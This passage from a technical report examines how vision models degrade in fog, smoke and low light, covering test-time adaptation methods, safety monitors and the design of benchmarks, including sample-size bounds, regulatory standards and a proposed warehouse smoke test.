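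*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (Kim, Hwang and Cho, 2026) examined the damage from Tent, a widely used method that adjusts a model's rescaling layers to lower the entropy of its predictions. On ImageNet-C, Tent raised CLIP's average accuracy slightly, from 24.5% to 25.2%, but under Gaussian noise it lowered accuracy from 11.1% to 5.2%. The adapted model's wrong answers were concentrated at confidences above 0.95, so a system that rejected answers with confidence below 0.9 would still have accepted many of them. The adapted model's calibration error was 40 points. In a test with ten equally common classes, it gave the same class for about a quarter of its answers.

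Kim and colleagues' own method, CDIM, tries to prevent this in three ways. It averages CLIP's class scores with scores based on DINOv2, a network trained without text, which stays fixed. It then lowers

average of H(pᵢ) − H(p̄),

where pᵢ is the prediction for image i and p̄ the average prediction over the batch. The first term makes single predictions more certain but leaves out the least confident 5% of images. The second keeps the model from giving every image the same label. Finally, CDIM lowers the scores of classes that the model has recently predicted often.

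| Test set | Mint (earlier method) | CDIM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 62.6% | 63.3% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 54.7% | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.1% | 79.2% | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.4% | 50.1% | 1.7 |

These gains on natural shifts are small. CDIM averaged 62.0%, about a point below the simpler TPS in Huang and colleagues' study, although the two teams' set-ups may differ. CDIM did much better on ImageNet-C, with 36.9% against 32.1% for the next best method. Its calibration error was only 4.8 points, and most of its wrong answers had confidences between 0.1 and 0.4, low enough that a refusal threshold would reject them.

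The results also depend on all classes being equally common, because CDIM pushes the model towards predicting each class equally often. The benchmarks meet this condition, but many real cameras do not. A wildlife camera, for example, records mostly empty frames, so CDIM could make the model report animals that are not there.

Changing conditions are harder than constant ones. When Kim and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions one after another without resetting the model, CDIM's accuracy fell from 36.9% to 34.6%. The accuracy of BATCLIP, another recent method, fell from 30.1% to 18.4%, well below that of the unadapted model. These results show that damage can accumulate over a long run, but they may not hold for slowly thickening fog, because each change in the test was abrupt.

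An adapted model is also no longer the one that engineers tested. A cautious operator could run the tested version alongside the adapted one and switch back to the tested version when the two start to disagree more often. Huang and colleagues suggest periodically resetting the model or storing information from earlier images outside its parameters.

### What to do after a warning

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. Switching to radar may help if glare has obscured the camera's view, but neither a second sensor nor noise removal will enable a model to recognise an overturned truck. If the object belongs to no known class, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any response that depends on getting a better label. A car does not need the label to avoid a collision if another sensor can measure the distance to the object.

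A simple monitor for an industrial robot compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. The same rule is too cautious for a car, which would be nearly unusable if it stopped for everything. A laser alone does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only have to slow down.

Slowing down is useful even when the cause of the warning is unknown. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a driver who can see 60 metres ahead has to slow from 100 to about 73 km/h to be able to stop within that distance on a dry road. Slowing also makes it safer to hand control to the driver. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels 139 metres in that time at 100 km/h but only 56 metres at 40 km/h. If the driver does not respond, the car has to stop somewhere safe by itself.

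A clinic can usually decline to give an automatic result. Staff can retake the photograph, use another machine or send the image to a specialist, but specialists can review only so many cases. A clinic that screens 200 patients a day and refuses 10% of images has 20 extra cases to review. If a faulty lamp raises the refusal rate to 40%, it has 80. Repairing the lamp would then help patients more than changing the threshold for refusing images.

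## What should a benchmark for hazardous deployment look like?

An operator setting a speed limit for fog or deciding when a drone should turn back needs to know how often the system fails in those conditions. Published benchmarks rarely supply that figure, because their builders mostly wanted to compare models or find out why models fail. A benchmark for hazardous deployment needs a different design, and nearly every part of that design adds expense or reduces experimental control or comparability.

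### Conditions inside the limits and just beyond them

A benchmark's test conditions should come from the system's operational design domain, which is the range of places, weather, light and speeds the system is meant to handle. A score on cartoon images, for example, is of little use to a harbour operator. Engineers can list the accidents they most want to avoid, such as a vehicle hitting a crouching firefighter, and work back to the scenes that could cause them. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a whole domain, because images can vary in too many ways. They recommend testing a safety monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, including faulty sensors, bad weather, familiar objects with an unusual appearance and objects of unknown kinds.

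The benchmark should also test conditions slightly beyond the domain, because smoke can thicken past the stated limit. There, the vehicle should recognise that it can't see well enough and then slow down or stop, whereas inside the domain it should detect obstacles and otherwise continue its task. A vehicle that always slows down or stops beyond the limit passes this part of the test, even if it never identifies an object.

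This increases the number of conditions, and it may tempt a developer to narrow the domain until the system passes. Narrowing is legitimate if operators stay within the limits, for example by keeping driverless cars in dry, sunny places. It doesn't help with a rescue drone, which has to work in smoke.

A benchmark should test each condition at several levels of severity. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures altered in ten ways, each at ten strengths. Accuracy usually declined gradually, but the shape of the decline depended on the alteration and the network. All five networks lost more accuracy when many small patches hid part of a picture, as falling snow would, than when one large patch hid the same area.

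Lohn proposes that certifiers define degrees of distance from the training data, estimate how often each occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This is a sensible way to connect a benchmark to a safety decision, though certifiers may well disagree about what counts as "far". Physical measurements such as visibility in metres leave less room for disagreement, but someone has to take them during every recording.

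### Realism and control

The main results should come from real recordings, because simulated weather leaves out effects that matter. But a real fire changes the smoke, the light and the background together, so an engineer can't tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy. Synthetic tests can cover more combinations of these conditions cheaply and help to choose which scenes to stage.

Filming the same scene before and after the smoke arrives removes some of this uncertainty. Researchers can also record the conditions of every image and separate their effects statistically, as Drenkow and colleagues do in their causal audits. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 pictures, mostly with short exposures by day and long ones at night.

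| Light | Accuracy, short exposure | Accuracy, long exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% (450 images) | 90% (50 images) |
| Night | 80% (50 images) | 75% (450 images) |

Overall, the model is right on 93.5% of the short exposures and 76.5% of the long ones, a difference of 17 points. Within each kind of light, the difference is only 5 points. The other 12 points arise because most long exposures are taken in the dark, so a company that shortened its exposures would gain far less than 17 points.

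The audit estimates the average causal effect of changing a factor V from v to v′,

E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)],

where M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The notation do(V = v) means that V takes the value v in every image, whatever would normally have determined it. A diagram of causes shows which other factors the comparison has to hold fixed, which in the example is the light.

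Drenkow and colleagues tested this on ten simulated domains, each with five linked corruptions of ImageNet pictures. They calculated the true effects by regenerating the images with one factor set by hand. The estimates were off by less than a point on average for each of three networks. Leaving up to four arrows out of the diagram added less than half a point to the average error.

The experiment also shows why testing one corruption at a time can mislead. Impulse noise alone lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points, but it lowered accuracy by only 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the domains where other corruptions were also present, probably because the network was already getting many of those images wrong.

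All of this evidence comes from altered or computer-generated images, partly because public photo collections usually no longer include the camera settings. A new benchmark can avoid that problem with almost no extra effort by saving the exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity with each image. It also has to include measurements of the hazard itself, such as smoke. Without them, auditors could attribute errors caused by smoke to the long exposures.

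Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, 2026) controlled the shift by choosing which existing recordings to hold out. They studied trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts road users' movements from their past positions and usually a map, but not from camera images. They took about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo. For each test, they held out the 15% that were most extreme or distinctive in one respect and trained five models on the rest. The table gives the average change from familiar scenes to the held-out ones.

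| Held-out scenes | Error in final position | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High score for safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinctive road layout | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The error in final position is the distance from the true end point to the nearest of six predicted end points. A forecast path counts as a predicted collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

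The random split is a good control because it shows that holding out scenes does almost no harm by itself. The causes are less clear in the test on irrelevant road users, because the held-out scenes were more crowded and the researchers had also deleted people and vehicles from them. The distinctive road layouts were mostly long, straight roads, which are simpler than the training scenes. The researchers trained each model only once per test, so small differences between models may be luck.

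The safety-relevant scenes had the smallest increase in position error of the three tests but the largest increase in predicted collisions. A benchmark that reported only position error would have ranked them as the mildest shift.

Navarro and colleagues also compared each model with a simple model that ignores the map and other road users, and with the same model's results under the random split. The two comparisons ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. On the safety-relevant scenes, the predicted collision rate of AutoBot, a small model, rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. The rate for Wayformer, a larger model, rose by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. A buyer who chose Wayformer for its smaller relative increase would get about twice as many predicted collisions as with AutoBot.

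These recordings contain no weather, so the test can't measure how well a system performs in fog. But its method would suit images. A team with 10,000 recordings of smoke could train a system on those with thinner smoke and test it on the 15% with the densest smoke, without staging anything new.

### Which errors matter

If smoke hides an obstacle completely, the model misses it because of the camera's limits rather than its training. The benchmark therefore needs a baseline that shows whether the image contained enough information to detect the obstacle. People can examine the same images without a time limit, while a survey of the room or a second sensor establishes where the obstacle was. Better training may help if people find an obstacle that the model missed. If they can't find it either, the vehicle probably needs another sensor or a lower speed.

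This evidence is imperfect because models sometimes detect things that people miss, as the best ones did on several of LAION-C's artificial distortions. Collecting it also takes a lot of work. The trials Li and colleagues ran with students would cover less than a tenth of their distorted images, even if no two students saw the same one.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a tenth of scenes have a person in the vehicle's path. One model misses 2% of these people and stops needlessly in 5% of the other scenes. Another misses 1% and stops needlessly in 15%. Over 1,000 scenes, the first model misses two people and makes 45 needless stops, while the second misses one person and makes 135. The second is better only if missing a person is more than 90 times as harmful as a needless stop.

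Most people would say that failing to stop is worse than stopping needlessly, at least for a vehicle that weighs a tonne. But a needless stop can also do harm, such as when a firefighter is waiting for equipment or a lorry is close behind a car. How to weight the two errors is a judgement about values, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own product. The benchmark should therefore publish both error rates, so that an operator can apply different weights.

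For the same reason, the benchmark should publish results for each condition as well as the average. An operator can then weight the results by how common each condition is in a particular place, as in the earlier foggy coast example. A good benchmark has to be large mainly because it needs a separate estimate for every condition.

### How many scenes are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of scenes, and each scene is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n scenes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

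(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 300 scenes without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenes without a failure. An operator who wants that assurance for fog, dust and darkness separately needs about 90,000 scenes.

Even a very good system can fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 scenes. Across five conditions, that chance rises to 78%. Allowing one failure per condition makes the test less strict, but each condition then needs about 47,000 scenes to support the same claim.

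The next table gives the best bound that the size of some existing tests would allow.

| Test | Scenes per condition | Bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (driving in bad weather) | About 1,000, including training images | 1 in 330 |
| LAION-C, one distortion at one level | 4,368 | 1 in 1,500 |
| ControlledShifts, one held-out set | About 6,750 | 1 in 2,300 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
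| ImageNet-C, one corruption at one severity | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

Only ImageNet-C is large enough to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000, and its fog is simulated. Models make far too many errors on all of these tests for the bound to apply. The test sets are a reasonable size for comparing models, which is what most of their builders wanted. Li and colleagues, for example, chose the size of theirs so that a 3-point difference between two models would be statistically significant.

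Counting video frames as scenes makes a test look much larger than it is. A hundred ten-second clips at 30 frames a second contain 30,000 frames, but if a model misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If the model gets either all or none of the frames in a clip right, the test has 100 independent scenes, and the bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.01%. Clips from the same fire or the same afternoon aren't fully independent either. The safest course is to count separate occasions and vary the site, obstacle and day.

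Safety engineering often requires lower failure rates than any of these tests could demonstrate. According to Lohn, the strictest level of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, corresponds to roughly one failure in 10,000 uses for systems that act only occasionally. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 scenes without a failure. For systems in continuous use, the strictest automotive level is about one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

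Lohn also calculates that a system processing ten images a second needs 99.999997% accuracy to reach one failure in 1,000 hours. This treats every wrong image as a failure, which is too strict for most vehicles because they can miss a pedestrian in one frame and still brake in time. The benchmark should instead score whether the system detects the pedestrian in time to stop.

These levels also apply to whole functions rather than single components, and redundancy can make a function more reliable than its parts. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million cases. But if the radar misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss 1 in 10,000. A benchmark can measure how often sensors fail together only if it records all the vehicle's sensors in the same scenes.

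### Keeping the test useful

A test loses value once developers can train on it. Even without the images, they can learn from the scores. Suppose a company submits to a 1,000-scene test 100 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, the best version will fail in only about 1% of the test scenes, by luck. The organisers should therefore keep the images private, limit the number of submissions and replace some of the scenes regularly.

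Outsiders can't check a private test set for wrong labels, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Publishing each group of scenes when it leaves the test would at least let them check the labels later.

Renewal also makes it harder to compare results from different years. As with ImageNetV2, a new set of smoke scenes could easily be harder than the old one by accident. To measure this, the organisers can keep several old models unchanged and run them on both sets. Suppose those models fail in 4% of the old scenes and 6% of the new ones. A new model that fails in 5% of the new scenes is then probably better than an earlier model that failed in 4.5% of the old ones. The adjustment is only approximate, because the new set may raise the failure rate of old models more than that of recent ones.

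The organisers should also record how much the test overlaps with each model's training data. Overlap makes a good score weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of smoke, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since a fire service wants a vehicle trained on smoke. Ideally, the record would list the training images that closely match test images and give the number of training images for each condition. Many companies keep their data private, so the minimum is a signed statement of which conditions the training covered and when data collection ended.

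### What standards and law require

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, sets the required safety level by how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation occurs and how easily a driver can control it. Moving to a more hazardous place can therefore raise the required level. According to Lohn's summary of the rules, for an error that could kill and that the driver can't control, the level is A, the most lenient, if the situation is very rare, and D, the strictest, if it is common.

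ISO 21448 covers dangers that occur when nothing has broken, as when the sun dazzles a working camera. A manufacturer has to test the conditions known to trigger dangerous behaviour, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles and covers training data, test data and monitoring after release. Neither document prescribes a set of test images or a failure rate that every perception system must meet, so the manufacturer has to set and justify its own criteria.

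Article 15 of the EU AI Act is less specific still. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no test or threshold, but it tasks the Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

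A provider could formally comply by running a weak test. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a checklist item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider that had run ImageNet-C could perhaps answer yes, although the results would be poor evidence of how well a vehicle's vision system would work in a dust storm.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with a high-risk use listed in the Act, such as biometric identification. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2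 August 2030.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to many of the machines in this report. The Act leaves motor vehicles and drones mainly to their own safety laws, and the 2026 regulation did the same for machinery. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, and must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection for machinery as relocated rather than dropped, but whether that proves true depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

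### A test for smoke, dust and low light

Suppose a small unmanned vehicle carries equipment through warehouses during a fire. It drives at 3 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 3 metres to stop. Its stated domain requires at least 8 metres of visibility and 1 lux of light, about as much as a candle gives from a metre away.

In each scene, the system approaches a person, a solid obstacle or an empty stretch of floor. It fails if it hasn't signalled a stop by the time the person or obstacle is 3 metres away. The benchmark counts needless stops separately. Outside the domain, the system passes if it slows down or stops because it can't see well enough, whether or not it detects the person or obstacle.

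| Condition | Inside the domain | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke in good light | Visibility of 20 m and 8 m | 4 m |
| Dust in good light | Visibility of 20 m and 8 m | 4 m |
| Low light in clear air | 10 lux and 1 lux | 0.1 lux |
| Smoke and low light | 8 m with 1 lux | 4 m with 0.1 lux |
| Dust and low light | 8 m with 1 lux | 4 m with 0.1 lux |

Here visibility is the distance V at which a dark object keeps only 5% of its contrast with the background. In even smoke and even light, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is about

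C = e^(−3d/V).

At the 3-metre braking distance, the obstacle keeps 64% of its contrast if visibility is 20 metres, 32% if it is 8 metres and 11% if it is 4 metres. These figures give a rough idea of what the camera could detect. The vehicle's own lamps would reduce contrast further, because smoke and dust reflect their light back into the lens.

The crew would stage the scenes in three fire-training buildings with smoke machines and harmless dust. It would run each day's scenes in clear air first, mark the positions and then repeat the scenes under the test condition. The camera should be on the moving vehicle, since wheels raise dust that a camera on a tripod would miss, and a drone's rotors would raise even more. The crew would also save the camera settings, the light and smoke readings and the output of a thermal camera and a lidar.

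The vehicle follows a fixed path at constant speed, so the model doesn't affect its behaviour until it brakes. Developers can therefore test other models on the same recordings. A developer with a different camera would need new recordings. The best systems should still drive the course themselves before anyone relies on them.

Staging 30,000 scenes for each condition would be impractical, since a crew that can stage 60 scenes a day would need 500 days per condition. Staging 600 scenes for each of the eight conditions inside the domain and 200 for each of the five outside it would require 5,800 scenes, or about 97 days of work. If a system passes every scene in a condition, the upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.5% inside the domain and 1.5% outside it, provided that the scenes are varied enough to count as independent.

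Machine-made smoke is easier to control than smoke from a real fire, but it is cooler and usually paler. The team should therefore also record about 100 scenes at real training fires. If a system failed in 3 of 600 staged scenes and 5 of 100 real ones, the staged results would understate the failure rate, and the operator should rely on the results from real fires. Synthetic smoke could help to choose further scenes, but its results shouldn't count towards the bound.

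Several people would then examine the images from every failure, mixed with an equal number from successes so that they can't guess which ones the model failed on. One building would supply public images for development, and the other two would supply the private test. The organisers would replace a third of the private scenes each year and run the same five old models on the old and new versions of the test. They would publish the number of missed obstacles and needless stops for each condition, so that a fire service could weight them by the conditions it expects.

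Even a perfect result would be weak protection by itself. If the vehicle meets 20 obstacles a day, a miss rate of 0.5% would mean one miss every ten days on average. The fire service could add a second sensor, but 600 scenes without a joint failure would still show only that both sensors miss the same obstacle less than 0.5% of the time. Any lower figure would depend on assuming that smoke doesn't impair both at once. The fire service could also limit the vehicle to 1 metre per second near people, which would cut its stopping distance from 3 metres to about 70 centimetres.
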